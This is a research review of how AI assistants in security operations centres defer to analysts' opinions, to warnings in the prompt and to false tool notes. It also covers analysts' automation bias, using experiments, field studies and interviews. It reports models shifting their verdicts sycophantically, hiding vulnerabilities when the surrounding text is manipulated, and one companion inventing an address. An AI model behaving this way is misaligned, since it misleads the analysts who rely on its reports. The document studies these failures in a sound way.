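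Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot a little less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. This differs slightly from what Cheng and colleagues found, perhaps because Cheng and colleagues compared approval with criticism, whereas both of Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbots were agreeable. People may like an assistant that takes their side but not want it to do so all the time.

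### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the experiments compared the sycophantic chatbot with different alternatives. Batista and Griffiths compared it with other sources of examples, and Cheng and colleagues compared it with a critic. An assistant can be worse than either and still be better than no assistant. Which comparison matters to a SOC depends on what the assistant replaces. If analysts would otherwise work alone, Conlon and Schwardmann's control group is the closest match. If they would otherwise ask a colleague who has not heard their guess, an assistant that improves on working alone could still make their decisions worse.

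The experiment by Cheng and colleagues also included no neutral replies, so it cannot separate the effect of approval from that of criticism. They had found that people often read neutral replies as implicit approval. An analyst might likewise think an assistant agrees with her guess when it summarises an alert without commenting on the guess.

The chatbots also differed in how much new information they gave. With Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot, over a third of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning, and these may have mattered more because the user was more likely to have overlooked them. In the number puzzle, the confirming chatbot gave only examples that fitted the user's guess, so people had little reason to revise it.

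Content seems to matter more than tone. Across Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the share of arguments supporting people's leanings best predicted whether they stuck to them, and flattery was the weakest predictor. In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, an affirming chatbot made attitudes more extreme than a challenging one did when both supplied facts, but not when they only validated or disagreed. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that a warm, human-like style did not change the effect of an endorsement on people's judgements. A curt assistant can therefore still mislead an analyst by what it leaves out. LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that MIT researchers are running an experiment that similarly distinguishes shifting an answer towards the user's beliefs from flattering or reassuring the user.

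Users could also check some answers more easily than others. A tax estimate can be recalculated from the tax schedule, but nobody can look up who was right in a quarrel or which view on gun control is correct. This may help explain why advice helped more in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, but none of these experiments tested it by giving people the same problem with and without a way to check the answer.

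One small experiment suggests that sycophantic assistants can mislead people even when they are able to check the advice. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to find faults in two programs that trained predictive models, each with four planted errors. The students used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, and they could run the code after a change to see how well the model performed. With the highly sycophantic chatbot, they corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time following unhelpful advice and finished with significantly worse models.

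This experiment is the closest to a technical investigation, but the comparison favoured the less sycophantic chatbot. A separate language model with access to the solutions identified the student's wrong beliefs for both chatbots. The less sycophantic chatbot then corrected those beliefs, and the other endorsed them. An assistant investigating a real alert has no access to solutions, so reducing its sycophancy would probably help less than this experiment suggests.

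Of the 24 students, 71 per cent said that the two chatbots seemed the same, and on average the students rated them as equally helpful and reliable. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw the affirming chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. General wariness of sycophancy may not help much, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants responded to the ordinary chatbot in much the same way whether or not they listed sycophancy among their concerns about AI.

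### Trials with working analysts

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have compared the judgements of working security or intelligence analysts given more or less agreeable assistants. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reviews recent research on language models in SOCs, including studies of analysts' queries, incident summaries and interviews, but describes no study that varied how readily the assistant agreed. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports an experiment on 32 intelligence analysts, but their task was to spot AI-generated images.

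The most closely related trial concerns automation bias. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, asked 167 professional security analysts to each classify 25 emails as malicious or harmless. These were real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI, a second saw a Microsoft AI agent's verdict with a short explanation, and a third received the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing that AI was involved.

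The agent made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible explanation. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46 per cent of the analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack, compared with 17 per cent of those working without AI. When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the verdict made no significant difference. Bono found that analysts accepted reassurance much more readily than warnings.

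Accepting reassurance was often the right decision. When the agent correctly called an email harmless, 86 per cent of the analysts who saw its verdict judged the email harmless too, while 65 per cent of those without AI did so. Each analyst's queue contained 19 harmless emails that the agent cleared correctly and one malicious email that it cleared by mistake. On these figures, seeing the verdicts would spare an analyst about four false alarms per queue but add 0.29 missed attacks. This is worthwhile only if a missed attack is less than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. The trial's scoring system gave four times as much credit for finding an attack as for clearing a harmless email. If a missed attack is twenty times as harmful as a false alarm, as assumed for the login from Portugal, the reassurance would do more harm than good.

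Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails the agent has already cleared, and the product closes those emails automatically. He works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes an earlier Microsoft trial in which 149 novices were 7 per cent more accurate with the company's Security Copilot. The survey notes that the trial was unblinded and that nobody outside the company has replicated it.

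Neither result measures sycophancy. Bono's agent gave its verdict without knowing what the analyst thought, whereas a sycophantic assistant would reassure an analyst who already believed the email was harmless. Its agreement might change fewer verdicts, since she was already leaning that way, but it might also stop her from running a check that would have changed her mind. A trial could separate these effects by recording each analyst's first guess, then varying whether the assistant sees it.

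### Which results apply to triage and threat assessment

An analyst deciding what to do about the login from Portugal is in a similar position to Conlon and Schwardmann's participants. She already leans toward one answer, has a short conversation with the assistant and then makes a single decision. The assistant may raise something she has overlooked, and she can also check its answer by ringing the employee's manager. Under these conditions, even a somewhat sycophantic assistant could leave her better off than working alone.

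The comparison between an analyst and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants is weaker when she relies on the assistant to find the facts. The participants read a full description of each problem before they stated a leaning, but an alert gives her only a starting point. If the assistant shows the device, the browser and any downloads for every alert, she sees the same evidence whatever she guesses. If she asks for signs of travel and receives only those, she is closer to someone given confirming examples in the number puzzle. She could move between these situations by changing her question.

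Threat assessment is more like the number puzzle. The same malware and servers may fit several groups, just as 2-4-6 fits several rules, and analysts may never learn who was responsible. They may also have defended a view for some time, as people do with political opinions. But unlike the puzzle's participants, analysts collect much of their evidence without the assistant, and colleagues may challenge their conclusions.

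The experiments were also much shorter than most attribution work. Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations lasted at most four minutes, and half of Batista and Griffiths's participants finished the study in under five and a half minutes. Repeated agreement over weeks might have a larger effect, or analysts might learn to discount it.

Changes in confidence matter more in a threat assessment than in triage. If a triage analyst becomes surer that an alert is harmless, this matters only if she closes an alert she would otherwise have escalated. In a threat assessment, the analyst states how confident she is, so an assistant that made her more certain without making her more accurate could make the document misleading even if she named the right group.

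## Tests of whether models change security verdicts to fit the context

Researchers can measure how much a model's verdict depends on opinion by keeping the evidence fixed and changing only the text around it. Two 2026 studies used this method when asking models whether code contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Neither varied what the user believed. Other researchers have, but with everyday and moral questions.

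### Authors, warnings and earlier verdicts

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 435 vulnerable functions in C and C++ and 435 safe counterparts, plus 2,212 vulnerable samples in Python and Java. They gave each model the same code with different introductions. Some introductions attributed the code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. Others reminded the model either that recognising safe code prevents delays or that missing a vulnerability could lead to a breach. A third set reported that an automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE".

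Each introduction therefore had a reassuring version and an alarming one. The table shows how many more of the vulnerable C and C++ functions each model flagged after the alarming version, in percentage points. A negative number means the model flagged fewer.

| Model | Junior author, not senior | Breach warning, not delay reminder | Marked "VULNERABLE", not "SAFE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +13 | +36 | +9 |
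| Llama 3.3 | +18 | +35 | +41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +17 | +20 | +25 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +22 | +26 | +28 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +24 | +30 | −9 |
| GPT 5.2 | −4 | +21 | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | +14 | +28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +20 | +4 |

The reminder about delays accounts for nearly all of the effect in the middle column. Compared with a neutral request, it cut the share of vulnerabilities that the models caught by 25 percentage points on average, while the breach warning made almost no difference. Telling a SOC's assistant that false alarms waste analysts' time might have a similar effect.

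On average, the author's seniority had little effect on the three commercial models at the bottom of the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 12 vulnerabilities only when the introduction named the senior engineer as the author, and 15 others only when it named the junior developer. These changes almost cancel out in the average, even though the verdict in each case depended on who was named as the author.

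Earlier verdicts had less predictable effects. GPT 5.2 flagged fewer vulnerabilities when told that another analysis had found one. Mistral Small 3 did too, but its shift changed from −9 to +22 points when the researchers instead wrote that the code had passed or failed its "pre-merge security checks".

The context mattered more when the flaw was hard to see. Changing the author moved detection by 17 points on average for flaws that take reasoning to find, such as a possible division by zero, and by 9 points for those with a recognisable pattern. Shahriar and colleagues also found that someone who controls the text around the code can use that text to hide vulnerabilities from a model.

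### Raising more alarms and telling good code from bad

Alarming introductions made the models readier to call code vulnerable, but no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 read that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable, the share of vulnerable functions it flagged rose by 28 percentage points, and the share of safe functions it flagged rose by 32. Across all the models and introductions, each extra point in the detection rate came with about one extra point in the false alarm rate.

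Half of the C and C++ functions were vulnerable, and so were between about 49 and 55 per cent of the functions that a model flagged. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of between about 1 and 1.2, so it gave almost no information about whether a function was vulnerable, however the code was introduced. Models would probably do better on easier code. These functions are an unusually hard test because each safe one is a repaired version of a vulnerable one, and the two can differ by a single line.

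The models' explanations also suggest that they were not reading the code more carefully. GPT 5.2 correctly changed its verdict from safe to vulnerable on nine functions when the introduction named the senior engineer. It identified the real flaw in only two of them, was partly right about two more, and described the wrong problem in the other five.

In triage, the value of a shift in verdicts can depend on whether the assistant has become more accurate or just flags more alerts of every kind. Suppose an assistant flags 70 per cent of attacks and 20 per cent of harmless alerts, and an alarming comment from the analyst raises both figures by 15 points. Among 1,000 alerts that include 20 attacks, the assistant would catch three more attacks and raise 147 more false alarms. If a missed attack is twenty times as harmful as a false alarm, the comment does more harm than good. A more accurate assistant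 could catch the same three attacks without the extra false alarms.

On these numbers, a reassuring comment that lowered both figures by 15 points would help, because it would prevent 147 false alarms and cause three missed attacks. But a SOC that wants fewer alarms can set a stricter threshold for every alert. If the threshold depends on the analyst's comments instead, two analysts could get different verdicts on the same login.

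### False reassurance from a tool

The second security study, *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), found that models treated reassuring and alarming information differently when they could check it. It examined how models use notes from static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it. Liu and Gao built their own analysis program so that they would know which notes were true. The study used 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions and 11 model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI.

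In the main experiment, some notes on vulnerable functions falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, often citing a line of code. Some notes on repaired functions falsely stated that a check was missing. The researchers compared the verdicts the models gave after reading these false notes with the verdicts the models gave after reading true notes about the same operations.

False reassurance made several models miss real vulnerabilities. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat caught 75 per cent of them when given true notes and 64 per cent when given false reassurance. In a later test of seven other models, the share caught fell by 13 to 19 percentage points for four of them. False warnings did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67 to 79 per cent, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found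 it.

The models seem to have accepted false reassurance mainly because they did not check it. In its original answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false reassurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79 per cent of the false alarms and 76 per cent of the false reassurances. Reassurance may be somewhat harder to refute, because the model must show that a check is absent rather than find one that exists, but this explains only part of the gap in its original answers.

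Notes giving false reassurance moved verdicts further towards their claim than notes raising false alarms did in six of the seven later models, and by 16 points more on average across all seven. This qualifies the earlier finding that context makes a model more or less ready to raise an alarm, because that effect alone would have moved verdicts by similar amounts in both directions. Unlike a label such as "SAFE", a note about line 12 gives a model something specific to check.

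The size of the effect varied between samples as well as models. Alibaba's qwen-plus seemed unaffected in the main experiment, but on a new set of functions, false reassurance cut its detection rate from 89 to 78 per cent. The study included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the seven later models ran with their reasoning turned off, so the strongest current models might check more.

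People in Microsoft's phishing trial showed a similar asymmetry, accepting an AI agent's wrong reassurance more readily than its wrong warnings. If a tool wrongly reports that a VPN explains the login from Portugal, an assistant might repeat the explanation without checking, and the analyst might then accept it.

### How the user's wording changes the answer

The effect of a user's opinion on a model's answer depends on how the user expresses it. *SWAY* measured this effect by adding opposite opinions to the same question, at three levels of certainty. The questions were about who was at fault in a personal dispute, which of two answers was better, and which side of a public debate was right. The score is the base-10 logarithm of how many times more likely a model is to give an answer when the user favours it than when the user opposes it.

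On the personal disputes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.13, meaning it was about 1.3 times as likely to give the answer the user favoured. Mistral Large 3 scored 0.52, or about 3.3 times as likely. Scores generally rose with the user's certainty, especially when the user phrased the opinion as a command. When Llama 4 Scout compared two answers, its score for commands rose from 0.28 at low certainty to 1.83 at high certainty, or from about twice as likely to nearly 70 times as likely. Opinions phrased as questions had almost no effect on that task. On the debate questions, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to move away from users who sounded certain.

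Asking for confirmation can affect models' answers differently from stating an opinion. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) put 20 personal decisions to 106 models, ranging from what to name a cat to which job to accept. On average, the models agreed 27 percentage points more often with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with the same sentence ending in "right?", partly because it is easier to agree that a name might be better than that it is better. The gap shrank to 21 points when the sentence was "I should go with Luna".

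Adding "right?" lowered agreement but a plain statement of the user's choice raised it, so the drop doesn't seem to come from resistance to confident users. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with the neutral question, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had settled on the choice. Parikh concludes that the models are reacting to the form of the request, since both versions reveal the same preference.

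An analyst who writes "I'm treating this as travel. Is that the best explanation?" might therefore get more agreement than one who writes "This is travel, right?". The comparison is loose, because liking a name is a good reason to choose it, while preferring the travel explanation doesn't affect who logged in.

Requests for reassurance also increased agreement. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open-weight models the same situations in eight wordings. Asking for reassurance made the models agree with unsupported assumptions 22 points more often and side 15 points more often with people whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong. Expressing distress had little effect on the first measure and added 5 points to the second. Other phrasings of the request for reassurance produced increases of 20 and 14 points, so the result doesn't depend on one wording.

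Models may also agree inappropriately more often when the user seems closed to disagreement. In tests of 14 models by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, they did so in 34 per cent of such cases, compared with 14 per cent when the user seemed open to disagreement. The two groups of cases contained different questions, so the user's manner may not explain the whole difference.

### Long conversations and stored profiles

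An assistant in a SOC may read hours of earlier conversation before it answers, and some assistants also store information about their users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that such context often makes models more sycophantic. The researchers could not test commercial chatbots' memory features, so they used a simple substitute.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content. They placed 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated questions and answers on mathematics, science and coding before the user's question. Inappropriate agreement fell by about 1.5 percentage points, so length alone did not increase it. Conversations that revealed someone's personal characteristics raised it by about 2 points, even when the conversations came from someone other than the user.

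A short profile of the user had a larger effect (7 points), but mainly when it came right before the question. When a long conversation separated the two, the total increase was only 2.4 to 3.5 points. A profile of someone else made little difference. The increase also varied by model, from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

These results suggest that a long session of reading logs may be less of a risk than a stored note that the analyst usually closes travel alerts, if the assistant reads that note just before a new alert. But the researchers wrote the conversations in advance and each model produced only the final reply, so the test doesn't show whether a model becomes less likely to disagree with an analyst after agreeing several times.

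### Current models compared with those of 2023 to 2025

Parikh's panel compares models released over about four years on the same questions. When the user added "right?", older models tended to agree slightly more than they did with the neutral question, while newer ones usually agreed less. Agreement changed by +4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and −19 for GPT-6 Astra; +7 for Claude 3 Haiku and −19 for Claude Opus 5.5; and +4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −9 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most of the small increases in the older models could be due to chance.

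This trend is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. When the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", both older and newer models resisted "right?", and release order did not predict how strongly. Newer models that resisted "right?" still agreed at least as often as usual when the user stated a settled preference. If developers have trained models on requests that end in "right?", a test with the same wording could make the problem look solved even though other wordings still sway the models.

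Claude Fable 5's results depended heavily on the test. In the August 2026 comparison of how much users' beliefs sway models, it scored about 0 in ordinary conversation, among the most independent results. But in Parikh's test, it agreed 32 points less often than usual after "right?" and 14 points more often after "maybe?".

Developers also report on sycophancy in system cards, the documents describing how they tested a new model. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" on sycophancy over Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which err in the other direction. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, which Parikh cites, describes a training reward aimed at reducing sycophancy after the company withdrew its GPT-4o update.

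In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, Sonnet 5 adopted users' suggestions almost four times as often as Opus 5. A SOC choosing between the two would learn more from that comparison than from either model's improvement over its predecessor, which does not show how often the new model still defers.

Current models are harder to sway than those of 2023 in some ways, but no single figure measures the change. For example, one test measured how readily Claude 1.3 gave way under pushback and another how readily Sonnet 5 adopted suggestions, so their results can't be compared. The two security studies don't show a trend either, because neither tested successive generations of models on the same code while varying the user's opinion.

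### From code review to incident triage

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have given models the same security alert with varying analyst opinions and measured how the verdict changed. Shahriar and colleagues left sycophancy out of their experiment because it requires a user who states a belief, which automated code review typically lacks. Their results and those of Liu and Gao show that context can change a security verdict, but not how much an analyst's guess would change it.

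Triage also involves deciding what evidence to collect, whereas in code review the model has the whole function in front of it. *HESP* (2026), a study of alert-triage agents, gives the example of a sudden rise in failed logins and web errors. Attackers trying stolen passwords could cause this, but so could an authorised security scan or an administration page exposed to the public network. Looking up the source address may return "malicious" for several of these causes. Checking the page's configuration would quickly show whether it was exposed, but an investigator will only check if they are still considering that explanation.

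An analyst's opinion could therefore affect the verdict by changing which evidence the assistant collects. If the analyst says that an attacker is trying stolen passwords, the assistant may never check the configuration. Its verdict could follow from the evidence it collected and still be wrong. Tests that give the model fixed evidence cannot detect this kind of error.

Wrongly closing an alert and wrongly escalating one also have different consequences. The instructions for a triage system in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) warn the model that a "false positive" verdict closes the alert, possibly with no further human review, while a "true positive" verdict sends it to an analyst. Someone will therefore probably notice a wrongly escalated alert, but perhaps not a wrongly closed one. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that a model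 that was effective at filtering out false alarms also often closed alerts about real attacks, even though no analyst had suggested that the alerts were harmless.

Models may defer more to a tool than to an analyst. Of the sources that Shapira and colleagues compared, the official result of a lookup tool was especially persuasive. They also tested cases where the user and another source supported different wrong answers. When the models changed their answers, they followed the source that seemed more trustworthy more often than they followed the user. An analyst's unsupported guess may therefore sway a model less than the tool's notes did in the code study.

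When a user reported that a lookup had returned an answer, most of the models changed their answers nearly as much as when they received the lookup result itself. The gap was wider when the user cited no tool. If an analyst misreads a VPN log and writes "the VPN log shows it was him," the assistant may give her mistake almost as much weight as the log.

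## What field studies and official statements show

Researchers have studied AI assistants used in SOCs, but as of December 2026 no field study appears to have measured whether those assistants shift towards the analyst's opinion. The studies do record what analysts ask for, how much of an assistant's work they keep and what they worry about. These details help show where an assistant could echo an analyst's guess and whether anyone would notice.

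### What analysts ask for

The largest record of everyday use comes from eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks for attacks. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts had volunteered for a pilot, and one of them sent about 600 of the queries.

Only about 4 per cent of queries, or roughly 120, asked the model for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. About 31 per cent concerned computer commands, typically a line of code that an analyst had found on a machine and wanted explained. Another 22 per cent asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11 per cent concerned scripts and other code. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer to receive evidence and decide for themselves.

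This pattern of use is reassuring because a question like "what does this command do?" gives the model no opinion to agree with, though the explanation can still influence the analyst's verdict. Singh and colleagues found that when GPT-4 was asked about commands, it often inferred their purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour, so an analyst who asks only for an explanation may receive something close to a judgement.

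Sycophancy is more likely in the writing requests. An incident description usually contains the analyst's conclusion, and Botas and colleagues found that models defer more on tasks that assume the user is right. If the analyst's note on the login from Portugal says the employee was "probably travelling", a model asked to make it clearer might remove the "probably".

The model also had no connection to eSentire's systems, so it received only what analysts chose to paste in, and company policy barred them from giving it confidential data. An analyst who suspected travel could have pasted only the details that fitted, and even a model with no tendency to agree would then have based its answer on a one-sided selection.

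Singh and colleagues sorted the queries by wording, subject and task. They did not record whether an analyst had stated a guess, and did not systematically classify the replies or check their accuracy. The study therefore cannot show how often GPT-4 agreed with a mistaken analyst.

### An AI companion in a university SOC

Newer assistants collect the evidence themselves. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, two doctoral students worked as Tier 1 analysts in a university SOC for about 14 months and built an AI companion based on what they learned. When an analyst gives it a ticket, the companion looks up the outside address in reputation services, searches the logs for the internal machine involved, identifies the machine's owner and drafts a report. It has read-only access to the SOC's systems.

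Other analysts could use the companion during the last four months. The researchers compared its drafts with the reports analysts filed on 108 tickets from that period. The six analysts who took part were all experienced, according to the managers, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

Analysts reused some or all of the companion's text on 91 per cent of tickets, but kept its verdict on 67 per cent and its recommended action on 69 per cent.

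| Companion's draft verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts changed 36 verdicts, and 34 of those changes made the alert look less serious. They never overturned a verdict of "benign". The analysts in Bono's phishing trial were also more willing to accept reassurance than warnings.

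The changes may well have been right, since most alerts in this SOC are harmless and the analysts knew things the companion did not. Of the 26 uncertain alerts the analysts closed as benign, 15 concerned a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. Attackers use these tunnels, but so do students running their own projects. According to the researchers, the analysts knew a base rate that the companion lacked.

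However, nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets. If an attacker had used one of those tunnels, the alert would have looked harmless to the analyst, who knew that students often use them, and the ticket would have looked like the others. The researchers examined the seven tickets that the companion labelled "malicious" and the analyst labelled "benign". They judged one to be a clear mistake by the companion and the other six to be matters of judgement. They had no such disagreement to examine on the 38 tickets that both labelled "benign", so any attack that both had missed would have stayed hidden.

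This agreement was probably not sycophancy, at least in the first draft. An analyst normally started the companion by giving it a ticket number or pasting in the alert, so it produced its first verdict without her guess as input. She then read its draft before filing her own report, so any undue influence at that stage would have been automation bias, with the analyst relying too much on the companion.

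#### How analysts checked its work

At first, the companion reported its lookup results as text. The analysts were unwilling to rely on the text even when it was correct, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then made the companion attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted. Analysts kept at least some of these screenshots on 90 per cent of later tickets. The companion handled 1.4 per cent of the SOC's tickets in its first four weeks and 47.9 per cent in its last four, though the researchers also revised its instructions during that time.

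A screenshot shows that a result came from the reputation service, not the model, but it cannot show that the companion looked in the right places. In the login case, a screenshot could prove that the Portuguese address had a clean reputation while the report never mentioned the unfamiliar device. Analysts did notice some of these gaps. On four tickets they told the companion that it had missed a step, and on 12 they filled in details about a device, user or network message that its tools had failed to find.

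The companion also invented a suspicious web address while investigating a tunnel alert. The address appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup, but it looked plausible because it fitted the pattern described in the alert. The analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the address had come from.

#### How analysts steered it

Analysts sent the companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. The researchers classed one message as steering the verdict, meaning that the analyst dictated the conclusion or remedy. Their example is an instruction to change the report to recommend blocking the tunnel service. The analyst is entitled to decide what her own report recommends, so a companion that obeys such an instruction is not necessarily sycophantic. It would be sycophantic if it also changed its account of the evidence to fit the recommendation.

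Another analyst told the companion that every address ending in the university's domain was harmless. A good assistant should take such local knowledge into account, but an intruder using a university machine would exploit that assumption. It is impossible to tell from the message alone whether the companion gave the claim too much weight.

Analysts could also influence the companion before it started by writing their own standing instructions, which set the order of its checks, the layout of its reports and when it should abandon a line of inquiry. On tickets where it followed an analyst's own instructions, the typical final report matched the draft by 98.2 per cent on a measure of shared wording, compared with 69.8 per cent under the original instructions.

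The researchers link this kind of tailoring to greater trust. Tailoring could also produce a companion that stops looking when its analyst would, and so repeats her blind spots. But layout is probably the main reason for the higher figure. When the researchers changed only the layout of the shared instructions, the match was 94.2 per cent.

#### How much time it saved

The three main users said that the companion saved them time, and the researchers put the saving at 30 to 50 per cent. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the companion and estimated that a usual ticket took 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, longer than their estimate of 8 minutes for a routine ticket but within their estimate for a complex one. The comparison is rough because the measured times include interruptions and the manual times are the analysts' own estimates.

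In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe a small trial that timed work on eight tickets, each done once by hand and once with an earlier version of the companion. They report an average time saving of about 40 per cent. The order made a large difference, because whoever repeated a ticket already knew what to look for. The companion cut the total time by 56 per cent when it came second, but was only 4 per cent faster than the manual repeat when it came first. First attempts averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the companion, but these were different tickets, with only four in each group.

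The time saved could improve decisions if analysts spent it on further checks. One analyst in the later study said the companion left more time for examining tickets in depth. The same analyst later reported never working on a ticket without it, which would leave fewer chances to assess an alert before reading the companion's assessment.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

An analyst who knows why an alert is real or false can more easily check an assistant's reasoning. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, tested this knowledge among 12 analysts at a European SOC. They gave the analysts six cases built from alarms the SOC had received weeks earlier. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a real problem and explain why in their own words. They could use their normal tools but not AI.

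The analysts reached the right verdict in 60 of 72 decisions (83 per cent). They gave a valid explanation in only 22 of those 60 (37 per cent), or 31 per cent of all decisions. Their explanation was wrong or too vague in another 35 of the 60.

In one case, a firewall rule for software developers had produced harmless alerts. Eleven of the 12 analysts correctly called them false alarms, but only one could explain the cause. Some confirmed that the activity had felt normal. The analysts did better on alerts from a scheduled security scan, which all 12 judged correctly and eight could explain. The explanation was easy to find because the SOC's equipment database listed the scanner by name.

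An analyst can reach the right verdict without much understanding because false alarms are common. Four of the six cases were listed as false alarms, so an analyst who always answered "false alarm" would have scored 67 per cent. The analysts did use the evidence, since they also recognised the real problems in 19 of 24 decisions. There is some doubt about the scoring, however, because the paper lists a case involving a Windows connection test as a false alarm but calls it a true alarm in a footnote.

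Experience and confidence did not reliably predict the quality of an explanation. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while another who rated their own SOC skills as low gave several good explanations. The best performers compared several log fields and checked them against the equipment database. Many analysts complained that information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or that database.

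These results suggest that a plausible but wrong rationale could be hard to spot. Suppose an analyst correctly senses that the login from Portugal is harmless but cannot say why. If the assistant tells her that the employee was using the company VPN, she has no explanation of her own to compare with it, and little reason to test it because the verdict matches her intuition. If the employee is actually on holiday, she closes the alert correctly but records a false reason. A colleague might later rely on that record and dismiss a thief's login as more VPN use.

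Moosmann and colleagues did not test this directly. People can often recognise a bad explanation even when they could not have written a good one, and some participants may have understood the alarms but explained them poorly under time pressure. The participants also worked alone, without the colleagues they would normally consult. Researchers could test this directly by showing analysts a mix of correct and incorrect explanations for alerts they had already judged, and recording which explanations they accepted.

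An assistant could also help with this weakness, since the companion in the university SOC gathered the kind of scattered evidence that many of these analysts failed to find. An analyst who asked it which machine caused an alert before offering her own theory might reach a better explanation than she could alone.

### What practitioners fear

Practitioners worry more about relying too much on AI than about it agreeing with them. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The interviewees, all of whom had used language models, included analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers, who test defences by simulating attacks.

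Interview participants rated five risks: hallucination, bias, declining model performance, leaks of sensitive data and over-reliance. They rated over-reliance highest, mainly because it could lead a SOC to miss an attack. One security chief, describing how concern had shifted away from false alarms, said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks."

A few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, lack of expertise and growing familiarity with the tool. They also mentioned that models can give coherent explanations for wrong answers, and that people feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. One manager predicted that staff would skip a review because the tool had worked well before, then keep skipping reviews until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing.

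These are all causes of automation bias. The list of risks did not include sycophancy, and participants did not name hearing their own opinion repeated as a cause of over-reliance. Their assistants may still have been sycophantic. The interviewers did not ask about sycophancy by name, and people may not recognise it when they experience it, as most of the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment failed to do.

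Thurner and colleagues separated accounts of actual use from predictions. Participants already used models to summarise threat reports, draft incident reports and train new staff. Most wanted help with security decisions, not full automation. Among the exceptions was the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, who said it had automated part of its handling of "impossible traveller" alerts, which are similar to the alert about the Leeds employee. Such a system can't echo an analyst's guess if no analyst gives it one, but there may also be nobody to notice when it wrongly closes an alert.

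Another participant proposed having a model compare each new alert with past ones and recommend what analysts had done in those cases. This could save work on routine alerts, but the model would also repeat any mistakes in the records.

The participants also disagreed about whether explanations are a reliable safeguard. Many wanted models to give their reasons and sources so that an analyst could check them. Others pointed out that sources can be unreliable and reasoning can sound good when the answer is wrong. Moosmann and colleagues' results support the second group's concern, since an analyst without a clear account of the alert would find it harder to spot flaws in such reasoning.

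Public discussions also suggest cautious use. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025 about language models in security operations. Posters mentioned general tools such as ChatGPT much more often than specialised security products. They associated the general tools with tasks such as writing scripts and reports, where errors are easier to check, and the specialised products with more automated triage.

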